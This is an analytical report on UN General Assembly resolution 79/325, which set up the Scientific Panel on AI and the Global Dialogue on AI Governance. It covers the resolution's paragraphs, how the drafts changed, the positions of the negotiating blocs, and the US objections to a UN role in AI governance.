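# The 2025 UN resolution creating the Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

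## What the resolution created

On 26 August 2025 the 193-member United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating two bodies on artificial intelligence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess existing research and report once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly UN meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern the technology. Neither body can make rules. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has twelve numbered paragraphs on membership, meetings, staffing and funding. The last covers a review in 2027–28, at which the Assembly may decide whether the two bodies continue.

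### Where the two bodies came from

The idea came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), based much of its case on a count of which governments had joined seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, among them the OECD's AI principles of 2019 and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. The sample left out regional agreements and the UN's own instruments, so those 118 countries may still have taken part in other international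 work on AI.

The advisers recommended an independent scientific panel, citing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one precedent, and a policy dialogue open to governments and others. The Assembly later adopted both in reduced form. The advisers had wanted the panel to publish quarterly research digests and ad hoc reports on new risks as they emerged. Instead, it must produce one annual report and may add thematic briefs when its members think them necessary. The advisers had also wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year and to let governments volunteer information about serious AI incidents. It meets once a year, and its purposes do not include sharing such information.

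Governments turned the proposals into a commitment on 22 September 2024, when the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation. In one of its annexes, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, states undertook to create both bodies but left the details open. They asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to work out those details. The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica were appointed and spent about eight months on the task. Paragraph 74 of the Compact, which appears with its numbering in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, also schedules a high-level review during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

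### Legal force and adoption without a vote

General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments. Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, the Assembly discusses and recommends. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, this is one reason diplomats work so hard for an agreed text, since a state that did not vote for a recommendation is less likely to carry it out. Resolutions have more force inside the organisation. UNITAR's *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute, treats every resolution as a mandate for the Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General. Resolution 79/325 depends almost entirely on that internal authority. The Assembly could establish a panel, instruct the Secretary-General to look for members and reserve a place on the UN calendar, but it could not oblige any government to attend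 the Dialogue or act on the Panel's findings.

Adoption without a vote means that the presiding officer asks whether the Assembly wishes to adopt a draft and no state calls for a vote. Roughly four in five Assembly resolutions pass this way. This is weaker than unanimity, because a state may let a text through and still object to parts of it. Spain's Foreign Ministry, in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), presented the outcome as reflecting "broad support from the international community". That description is fair but incomplete, because two governments entered reservations within minutes, according to the automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). Argentina dissociated itself from the entire resolution, as it had from the Pact for the Future. The United States thanked the co-facilitators for steering the text to consensus,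 then dissociated itself from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

The United States could have forced a recorded vote on the AI resolution, in which the UN publishes each country's choice. It did so later in the same meeting on an unrelated text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, and lost 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. So in August 2025 the United States disliked parts of the AI resolution but chose not to oppose it. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, the United States did ask for a recorded vote, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports.

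The President of the General Assembly, not the United States, submitted the text, according to the UN library's entry for the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), dated 18 August. The United Nations' *Action Phase* explains that this is ordinary practice. When the Assembly mandates its President to lead consultations, the President appoints ambassadors as facilitators and can table the result in the President's own name once they reach consensus. Descriptions of resolution 79/325 as an American initiative probably confuse it with resolution 78/265 of March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the Biden administration led that earlier resolution.

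### The Panel: paragraphs 1 to 3

Paragraph 1 sets out the Panel's mandate. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or an employer. They synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, but their mandate does not include running their own experiments or model tests. Each year they must give the UN one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They could report how reliably a certain safety test detects dangerous behaviour in AI models, for instance, but could not tell governments to make the test compulsory.

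The Panel's members elect up to three Vice-Chairs and a pair of Co-Chairs from their own ranks, and the Co-Chairs must be split between the developed and the developing world. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. The Panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, and its Co-Chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear states' views. Assembly President Annalena Baerbock chaired an informal briefing on the Panel on 19 June 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The resolution does not give states a right to approve or amend the report.

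Under paragraph 2, candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest as part of the nomination, including financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality. If the Assembly appoints them, they must keep the disclosure up to date. They must also commit to taking a substantial part in the meetings, drafting and reviewing. The paragraph does not require the disclosures to be published, and it has no rule on what a member with a declared conflict must do, such as withdraw from a chapter.

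The procedure for choosing members, in paragraph 3, has several stages:

- The Secretary-General publishes an open call with selection criteria, so that anyone qualified can apply.
- From the candidates he draws up a list of 40, weighing expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance of geography and gender. He must give "due consideration" to people whom governments nominate.
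- The General Assembly appoints the members.

No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible. With 40 seats, the panel must therefore include at least 20 nationalities. The United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, can have at most two members each. Speaking after the adoption, Britain's delegate said the nationality cap exists solely for geographic balance and creates no "national entitlements or country slots". The text supports that reading, since it sets a maximum but no minimum for each country. But it leaves the last step in choosing members to governments, and it has no rule for what happens if the Assembly objects to a name on the list.

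### The Dialogue: paragraphs 4 to 8

The Assembly described the Dialogue in paragraph 4 as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices and lessons learned. It tied these discussions to two aims, helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides between and within countries. Seven subjects follow:

- the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
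- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications, high-performance computing and the skills to use it;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- the interoperability of different governance approaches, meaning how well one country's rules fit with another's;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems, in compliance with international law;
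- open-source software, open data and open AI models.

The list follows the word "including", so it is not exhaustive. It is also very broad for a two-day meeting. A government worried about losing control of advanced AI could raise that under safety or human oversight, and one with few data centres could raise the shortage under capacity. The text does not rank the subjects, so the people who run each Dialogue have to choose among them.

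Paragraph 5 sets the format of the Dialogue, which takes place every year alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. It consists of a plenary meeting open to governments and other participants, with a segment for high-level government representatives, the presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. Under paragraph 7, the President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each meeting, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. They identify the main topics and afterwards write a summary on their own. Because governments do not negotiate the summary, the Co-Chairs can record disagreement freely, but the text is not binding on anyone.

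Paragraph 6 of the resolution provided for a launch meeting in New York during the Assembly's high-level week, which took place on 25 September 2025. The meeting was informal and took no decisions. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) named three problems for the Dialogue: the concentration of AI research and data centres in a few companies and countries, rules that lag behind the technology, and AI's demand for energy. Guterres told the meeting that for the first time every country would have "a seat at the table of AI". The United States stayed away, CSIS reports, but Microsoft and Meta spoke. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for action on capacity gaps between nations, while Meta urged other governments to follow the American AI Action Plan. Guterres also opened the call for Panel candidates around the time of the launch, according to IISD's *UN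 Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, and it closed on 31 October.

The Assembly decided to hold the first full Dialogue in Geneva in 2026, back-to-back with the AI for Good Global Summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. It decided to hold the second in New York in 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals. The New York meeting is scheduled for 3–4 May 2027, and its Co-Chairs are the UN ambassadors Jihoon Cha of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

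These two have a harder task than the Co-Chairs in Geneva. Under paragraph 8 they must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance", taking account of the earlier summaries and contributions from other participants. The result feeds into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. This is the only point where governments are supposed to agree on substance, and the text does not specify what form the agreement should take. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that earlier drafts had provided for a negotiated declaration or a resolution. The United States objected even to the softer wording, calling such agreement unnecessary and at odds with open and frank discussion.

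If the Compact's review takes place in 2027, it will come less than eight months after the New York Dialogue. The Assembly referred to it as a 2027 meeting in its December 2025 twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*. The new Co-Chairs were already shaping a roadmap in November 2026, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged them to use the Panel's work to guide the consultations.

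### Money, scope and renewal: the preamble and paragraphs 9 to 12

The Assembly encouraged UN agencies, within their existing mandates and resources, to draw on the Panel and the Dialogue when they help countries build AI capacity (paragraph 9). It asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support for the two bodies, also "within existing resources and mandates" (paragraph 10). It encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to give money voluntarily, for example to pay for participants from developing countries to travel (paragraph 11). Donors' contributions must be public.

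Just before the adoption, a Secretariat official told delegates that the activities it could price were expected to cost $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026. Those sums excluded travel and daily allowances, which the Secretariat assumed donors would cover, and much of the cost of meetings, because nobody yet knew how long or where the Panel would meet or what conference services it would need. The official added that the UN's ability to carry out the mandate would depend on whether it had enough cash, including voluntary contributions. Britain called the lack of clarity about costs regrettable. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from AEI, a Washington think tank sceptical of the project, points out that Panel members receive no pay and that experts from poorer countries may struggle to spare the time. Voluntary contributions could help with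 travel, but the resolution makes no provision for members' working hours.

Under the preamble, the resolution and the activities of both bodies "are limited to the non-military domain". After the adoption, Russia drew attention to this clause and named other UN forums for military questions, including the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The limit is easy to apply to a weapon but harder to apply to a general-purpose model that can write software for a hospital or find flaws in an enemy's network, and the resolution contains no test for such cases.

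The Assembly also did not guarantee either body's future. Under paragraph 12, the continuation of their terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" during the high-level review. The paragraph sets no expiry date and does not specify what happens if governments make no decision at the review. The Assembly appointed the first Panel members during its 80th session for three-year terms that run past the end of the 82nd, so governments could be deciding whether to keep the Panel while those members are still serving.

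## How governments bargained over the text

The negotiations began on 17 January 2025. The co-facilitators, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, consulted governments through the winter. On 19 March they issued a zero draft, the UN's term for a first full text. Delegates went through it in five readings, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). Revisions followed on 15 May, 4 June, 24 June and 17 July.

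The co-facilitators had planned to finish earlier. In a letter sent with revision 2, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) announced one more consultation, on 11 June, to be followed soon afterwards by a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. They wrote two more revisions before starting that procedure. On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated revision 4 and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. The United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025), posted on 19 August, has a fifth revision attached, in a file dated 1 August. The resolution that the Assembly adopted a week later differs from revision 4 on three points of substance: nominations by governments, the limit on members from one country, and what the Dialogue should produce.

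### What each side wanted

The Group of 77 and China, the bloc of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN, wanted governments to have the central role in both bodies. Kenya negotiated for the bloc and Iraq delivered its statements. At the opening consultation, the Group of 77 (2025) called for a Dialogue with a "strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would shape its results. It also said that many developing countries lack the connectivity, skills and expertise they need to benefit from AI.

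By 19 February the Group of 77 (2025) had a design for the Panel based on the UN's climate panel. Government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect a bureau, and independent scientists would contribute through working groups. The bloc also wanted the Panel to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly for developing countries.

On 14 March the Group of 77 (2025) defended this structure as a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. It asked for fellowships or training programmes. It also proposed splitting the Dialogue into two tracks, one for governments to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, and one for academics, companies and civil society to discuss technical and ethical questions. The bloc wanted the Dialogue to lead to policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks or some other definite result.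 It wanted an annual Dialogue to stay in one place, because moving it each year could make it harder for developing countries to take part.

Denmark, speaking for the European Union, told the Assembly that the EU's priorities were the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to non-governmental participants. Britain wanted members chosen on merit who would act independently of governments and other interested parties. It put scientific and technical excellence first but also strongly supported geographic diversity and including perspectives from developing countries. So both sides accepted that poorer countries needed a place on the Panel, but they disagreed about how much governments should steer it.

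Iran, which belongs to the Group of 77, took the hardest line on state control. Its delegate said the choice of panel members must stay "firmly under the authority of member states", according to the United Nations transcript of the adoption meeting. Iran accepted that companies and civil society could contribute, but only in a supporting role and within their own mandates.

### Companies and civil society

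Industry groups wanted company scientists on the Panel and feared a new venue for negotiating rules. ICC (2025), the International Chamber of Commerce, argued that the private sector has much of the expertise on AI. It asked for a clear statement that the Panel would not conduct new research, and it supported non-binding outcomes for the Dialogue, which would keep it out of arguments over wording. CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, also wanted industry representatives on the Panel and mechanisms to prevent "undue political interference" in its work.

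Civil society groups also feared political interference, but were equally wary of companies. In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven organisations and three individuals criticised the zero draft's "government-centric approach" and asked for safeguards against corporate capture and state dominance. They noted that the draft mentioned human rights only once and gave no role to the UN's human rights office. They also opposed holding the first Dialogue in New York, where they said activists from developing countries would face risks, and suggested Geneva instead.

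Both lobbies, ICC and the letter's signatories, objected to the word "intergovernmental" in the zero draft, which described the Dialogue as an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform". ICC thought the word could lead to separate tracks, which the Group of 77 wanted, and proposed the Global Digital Compact's phrase, "governments and all relevant stakeholders". The final text uses the Compact's phrase and does not create separate tracks. The EU also wanted an open Dialogue, so the lobbies cannot take sole credit.

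Outside groups had little chance to press such points in person. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, complained that the organisers invited them only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The official timetable also lists only two meetings, a consultation on 18 February and an information session on 2 April, and a three-week window for written submissions in February. Both meetings took place before revision 1, so non-governmental groups had no scheduled session on the later designs for the Panel. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, also found civil society's role limited. Manger works on AI governance at the German Foreign Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

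### Who would choose the Panel

The co-facilitators changed the Panel's design more than any other part of the text. Their first outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), proposed a selection committee to oversee open nominations. The Group of 77 "strongly" rejected this proposal because, under its own plan, member states would elect the bureau.

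In the zero draft, the co-facilitators tried to satisfy both sides with two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint a 20-member Expert Committee to run the research and oversee everything the Panel published. The General Assembly would elect a 40-member Advisory Committee, with seats divided equally among the UN's regional groups, to "contribute" to that work. ICC liked the small Expert Committee because it could work quickly. The signatories of the ARTICLE 19 letter worried that the Advisory Committee might "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings, because the draft did not define how much weight the committee's contributions would carry.

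Revision 1 merged the committees into a single Panel of 40. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a separate Independent Appointment Committee of 20 would choose the members. The Secretary-General would appoint ten of the 20, and a new subsidiary body of the General Assembly, the Plenary on AI, would elect the other ten from governments' nominees. The Plenary would also meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work, give it input, and set the date and place of the next Dialogue. Revision 1 came closer than any other draft to the governmental plenary that the Group of 77 had asked for, but it also included a form of the selection committee that the bloc had rejected.

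Three weeks later, revision 2 dropped both the Appointment Committee and the Plenary on AI. The Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the General Assembly to appoint. Apart from the Dialogue, the Panel's only regular contact with governments would be one discussion a year in the Assembly.

Revision 2 satisfied neither camp. Global Partners Digital, which had signed the April letter, called it "a clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) and said it gave states too much control over appointments. The group reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support the draft either, and wanted arrangements that put member states first and gave developing countries more help with their AI policies. Global Partners Digital overstated the change when it warned of a "purely state-led" selection, because the Secretary-General would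 still pick the names. But the Assembly would make the final decision, which revision 1 had left to the Appointment Committee.

The basic procedure stayed in the text to the end, but governments bargained over its details. In revision 3, the co-facilitators increased the discussions with the Assembly to as many as two a year, and in revision 4 they specified that the Panel Co-Chairs would take part. These changes restored some of the contact that governments had lost when the Plenary on AI was dropped, but not the Plenary's powers over appointments and the Dialogue.

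In revisions 2 and 3, the Secretary-General had to give due consideration to panel nominations from member states "and other nominations". The co-facilitators cut that wording from revision 4 and told him instead to take into account candidates from countries at varying levels of technological development. The final text keeps the new language and restores due consideration, but only for governments' nominees. That is a gain for the Group of 77, which had sought a larger role in nominations, though it falls well short of the control that Iran wanted.

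The limits on membership changed just as often:

- Revision 2 had no numerical limit.
- Revision 3 allowed at most two members of the same nationality and barred UN employees.
- Revision 4 allowed at most two members with the same affiliation, such as a company or university, and had no nationality limit.
- The final text applies the limit of two to both nationality and affiliation.

One large company could have filled many panel seats under revision 3 with staff of different nationalities, and one country could have done the same under revision 4 with experts from different employers. The final version prevents both. Rahimi-Midani objected that it might also exclude highly qualified people with dual nationality or overlapping institutional ties.

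### What the Dialogue would produce

Paragraph 8, on the outcome of the Dialogue, shows most clearly how the two sides compromised. The Group of 77 wanted a definite result agreed by governments. ICC and the civil society groups did not want the Dialogue to become a negotiation, and the United States objected even to the final wording when the resolution was adopted. The co-facilitators tried six versions of the paragraph.

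| Draft | Who would be in charge | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Dialogue Co-Chairs | A summary of the discussion |
| Revision 1, 15 May | Dialogue Co-Chairs, in years when the meeting is in New York | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt |
| Revision 2, 4 June | Not specified | A chapter on AI governance in the high-level review |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Two new co-facilitators | A separate resolution before the high-level review |
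| Revision 4, 17 July | Co-facilitators of the high-level review | A negotiated declaration as input to the review |
| Final text, 26 August | Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue | Agreement on "common understandings" as input to the review |

Revision 1 was the most ambitious version on negotiated outcomes. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the Dialogue would have rotated between Geneva and New York under that draft. If it had alternated every year, governments would have negotiated a new declaration every two years. Iran later listed a negotiated outcome every two years among the Group of 77's main demands.

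Revision 2 removed this. Governments were going to hold the high-level review anyway, and a chapter on AI would have been one part of a much wider text on digital policy. The Group of 77 refused to support that draft, and in revision 3 the co-facilitators offered a resolution devoted to AI governance, which the General Assembly would have adopted before the review began. CADE reports that the plan was contentious.

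Under Revision 4, governments would still hold "intergovernmental negotiations", but on a declaration that would feed into the review, and the Assembly was no longer required to adopt that declaration. Companies and civil society groups could have endorsed it, which might have made it more attractive to countries that wanted them involved, but a company could then have endorsed a text it had no part in negotiating.

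The final version replaced "negotiations" with "consultations". Revision 4 had also called for "a declaration reflecting common understandings on priority areas", but the UN General Assembly kept only the common understandings and dropped the declaration. CADE considers this the most significant change from revision 4.

The result gave each side part of what it wanted. Governments still have to seek agreement before the high-level review, but they don't have to negotiate a formal document. Other participants can contribute but can no longer endorse the outcome. The Group of 77 gave up more than the change of wording suggests, because the task of seeking agreement now falls only to the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027. No later Dialogue has to produce more than a summary.

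### Capacity-building, disclosure and the remaining clauses

The Group of 77 did better on capacity-building, which it called its first priority. In revision 2, the list of topics for the Dialogue covered the subject only with the words "capacity gaps". In revision 3, issued a week after Global Partners Digital reported the bloc's refusal, the co-facilitators added access to AI applications and high-performance computing, and a new paragraph on the work of UN agencies. The timing suggests a concession, but a limited one, since the agencies must use their existing resources and the fellowships never appeared.

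The paragraph on agencies also became softer in July. Under revision 3, the Assembly would have decided that the work of the two bodies "shall contribute", together with UN agencies, to cooperation on capacity-building. From revision 4 on, the Assembly only stresses that their work "will contribute" and encourages the agencies to take it into account. In legal drafting, "shall" normally expresses an obligation and "encourages" does not, although CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) treats the new wording as stronger.

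The zero draft made disclosure of conflicts of interest compulsory, stating that candidates "shall provide" it. Revision 2 only "encourages" candidates to disclose, though it covers "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts and asks members to keep their disclosures up to date. The April letter had requested continuing disclosure, so the request for updates was a gain for civil society. In revision 3, the co-facilitators made disclosure compulsory again but shortened the phrase to "all conflicts of interest", leaving the final text stricter than revision 2 about whether members must disclose but less explicit about what counts as a conflict.

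The military exclusion widened with each draft from June onwards. The preamble to revision 2 said only that the Compact was limited to the non-military domain. Revision 3 applied that limit to the resolution itself, and revision 4 extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly adopted the wording in revision 4. In June, Global Partners Digital had warned that the exclusion could leave out many systems with both civilian and military uses, even where they affect human rights.

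The plan for a secretariat became less ambitious over successive drafts. Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General was to set one up with help from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. Under revision 2, he only had to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" within existing resources, and the draft named no agencies. Revision 3 added a reference to the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. In February, the Group of 77 had suggested a dedicated coordinating office, but that idea was not adopted either.

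In drafts up to revision 2, the Panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed" in 2027–28. The Group of 77 had argued in March that neither body needed such a review and that both should have continuity. Revision 3 and later drafts made the review optional by providing that the Assembly "may" consider the matter, which looks like a concession to the bloc. But the same sentence also newly allowed the Assembly to decide whether the terms of reference would continue at all, which gave opponents an opening to end them.

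### The statements at adoption

Costa Rica, speaking for both co-facilitators on 26 August, called the two bodies the first pillars of a new multilateral architecture for AI. Iran joined the Group of 77's statement but regretted that the text had "largely disregarded" the bloc's priorities, which Iran listed as the governmental plenary, a central role for states in nominations, the negotiated outcome every two years and the fellowships. This criticism was too harsh on nominations, given the clause restored after revision 4, but the other three priorities are missing from the text.

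Russia spoke favourably of the resolution and wanted the International Telecommunication Union to play a key part in setting technical standards for AI. It also condemned "unilateral measures" that hold back technological development, probably a reference to sanctions and export controls. China welcomed both bodies and promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization it had proposed the month before.

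Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the EU was pleased to join the consensus, and that it showed the UN could still respond to new technology. It also said the process had been "tougher than expected" and the EU was "not entirely satisfied with the final text", but did not name the provisions the EU disliked. The Group of 77 (2025) also joined the consensus and called the outcome balanced. It said it had shown considerable flexibility, but that this did not mean it was willing to give up its core priorities. These included capacity-building, participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and the continuity of both bodies "under a strong intergovernmental framework".

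## Whether the UN should have this role: the US objection and the replies

The United States let resolution 79/325 pass in August 2025 but less than six months later voted against appointing the Panel's members. American officials had warned about global control of AI from the start, but over those months they went from stating reservations about the two bodies to rejecting the UN's role altogether.

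### From reservations to a "no" vote

After the Assembly adopted the resolution, the American delegate said that progress lay in sovereignty and independence, "not global governance nor technocratic control", according to the UN transcript. The delegate warned that broad overregulation stifles innovation and makes censorship more likely. But the US also recorded an interpretation of the text that it could accept, in which the Panel is "a non-binding international independent scientific process".

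The United States took a sharper tone four weeks later. On 24 September Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He mentioned neither the Panel nor the Dialogue, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He called social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" ideological fixations that endanger progress. That autumn the United States told the Assembly's disarmament committee that efforts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive".

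CSIS treats the September speech as a break with earlier American policy. Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, in 2020. His second administration declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in early 2025, but it did not explicitly reject global governance at that point. American doubts about new UN bodies predate the speech. In a confidential paper seen by Devex, a news outlet on international development, the Biden administration called proposals for new UN panels and mechanisms "premature" because it was not yet clear what existing agencies could not do. Trump's officials go further and do not think the UN should fill any such gap.

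On 12 February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 people Guterres had recommended for the Panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Argentina, which had dissociated itself from the whole resolution in August 2025, either voted in favour or did not vote.

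Ukraine abstained because the vote was on the list as a whole, so no government could reject a single name. Its delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links to Russian state institutions. Ukraine also joined the European Union's statement welcoming the Panel. The US objection was much broader. Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the American mission, called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN summary of the meeting. She also complained that the selection of members had not been transparent.

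Kratsios went further the same month in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He said that the US rejected global governance of AI outright, and he named the Dialogue as one of the forums that keep up "a general atmosphere of fear". By then the Dialogue had held only its launch meeting, which the US had skipped.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, to the first full Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that she spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty, and describes the US participation as working-level, below ministers. The EU's speaker, Roberto Viola, was also an official and not a minister, so Strickland's rank alone is weak evidence of a snub. Her attendance also gives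 little reason to think that American policy had softened.

### The American case

The sovereignty argument is partly about who should answer for decisions on AI. Kratsios says governance has to be local because it must serve the needs of particular people. A national parliament can repeal a bad AI law, and voters can remove the people responsible, but voters have no such control over a UN body. In addition, many UN members are authoritarian states. Lovelace said the US would not cede authority to international bodies that such governments might influence, and she accused them of wanting "controlled surveillance societies". According to CSIS, the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains a similar complaint about the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence in international AI governance.

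The second objection is that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, as Lovelace urged. This has some force when the UN is short of money, because staff who organise meetings on AI are not available for other work.

But the mandate argument is legally weaker. Article 1 of the UN Charter lists cooperation on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems among the organisation's purposes, and the Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope. The US relied on that breadth in 2024, when it led the Assembly's first resolution on AI. The Dialogue also covers human rights, which Lovelace counted as a core mission. Russia raised a narrower version of the objection in the Security Council in September 2025, saying it was hard to see how AI in general fitted that body's responsibility for peace and security. It still supported the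 Panel and the Dialogue, which belong to the Assembly.

The US economic argument rests on the view that using AI too little is the greater danger. Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, whose potential he said the world had left unrealised for decades. He argued that policy built around speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The claim about competition is plausible, because large firms can usually absorb the cost of complying with rules more easily than small ones. Kratsios does support rules for particular sectors and uses, and says the public will not trust AI without safeguards for children, workers and intellectual property.

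He also offered developing countries an alternative, saying the US would help them with the money and technical skills they lack. The Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and other agencies had started programmes to finance imports of American AI, and a new Tech Prosperity Corps would send volunteers to help apply it in public services. The UN bodies cannot match this because the resolution gives them no money for computing power or training. A government that needs a data centre more than it needs international discussions could reasonably prefer the American offer.

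The US has also built its own partnerships. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favouring growth in AI. Costa Rica, which had helped draft resolution 79/325, and El Salvador, whose ambassador was about to co-chair the Geneva Dialogue, joined Pax Silica the same month. Both seem to have thought they could work with the US and the UN at the same time.

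### Why other governments want a universal forum

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that the US had called for a vote in February and repeated the bloc's demand for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries. Spain, on behalf of both co-facilitators, argued that AI makes countries depend on each other in ways that no state can regulate alone.

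*The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, by Tony Oweke, makes the fullest version of this case. Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI, so he is not a neutral observer. He argues that the UN is the only platform where every country can help shape global rules. He compares AI with tax and debt, where developing countries are now using the UN to try to change arrangements that richer countries or creditors largely designed. They have found those arrangements hard to correct, so they want a say on AI before the rules settle.

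African governments made the same point in the Security Council debate. Algeria said that Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. Sierra Leone wanted a global framework to limit the power that a few countries and companies hold over everyone else. Without one, people in African countries will use systems that foreign companies build under foreign law.

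Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. In the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants said that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about access to the most advanced American models, after the US government had put the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 on hold. Kratsios had promised partners systems under their own control, but a country that relies on American models can still lose access to new ones through a US government decision on which it has no vote.

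However, a seat at the UN gives a country little influence over the companies that build AI. CSIS thinks the American refusal makes the Dialogue substantially less relevant in the near term, because meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads in AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) calls the two bodies "mostly powerless" but also the most globally inclusive approach so far. Chatham House hopes they will produce norms that matter even though they are not binding. The case for the UN therefore depends on governments and companies choosing to follow what it produces.

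### China's two tracks

China backs the UN's role and wants it to centre on capacity-building. In February its delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In the Security Council, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, promised developing countries 200 training and support programmes on AI and the digital economy. He also condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. China's position appeals to poorer countries. It also serves China's own interests because, as CSIS points out, norms that need broad international agreement would dilute American influence.

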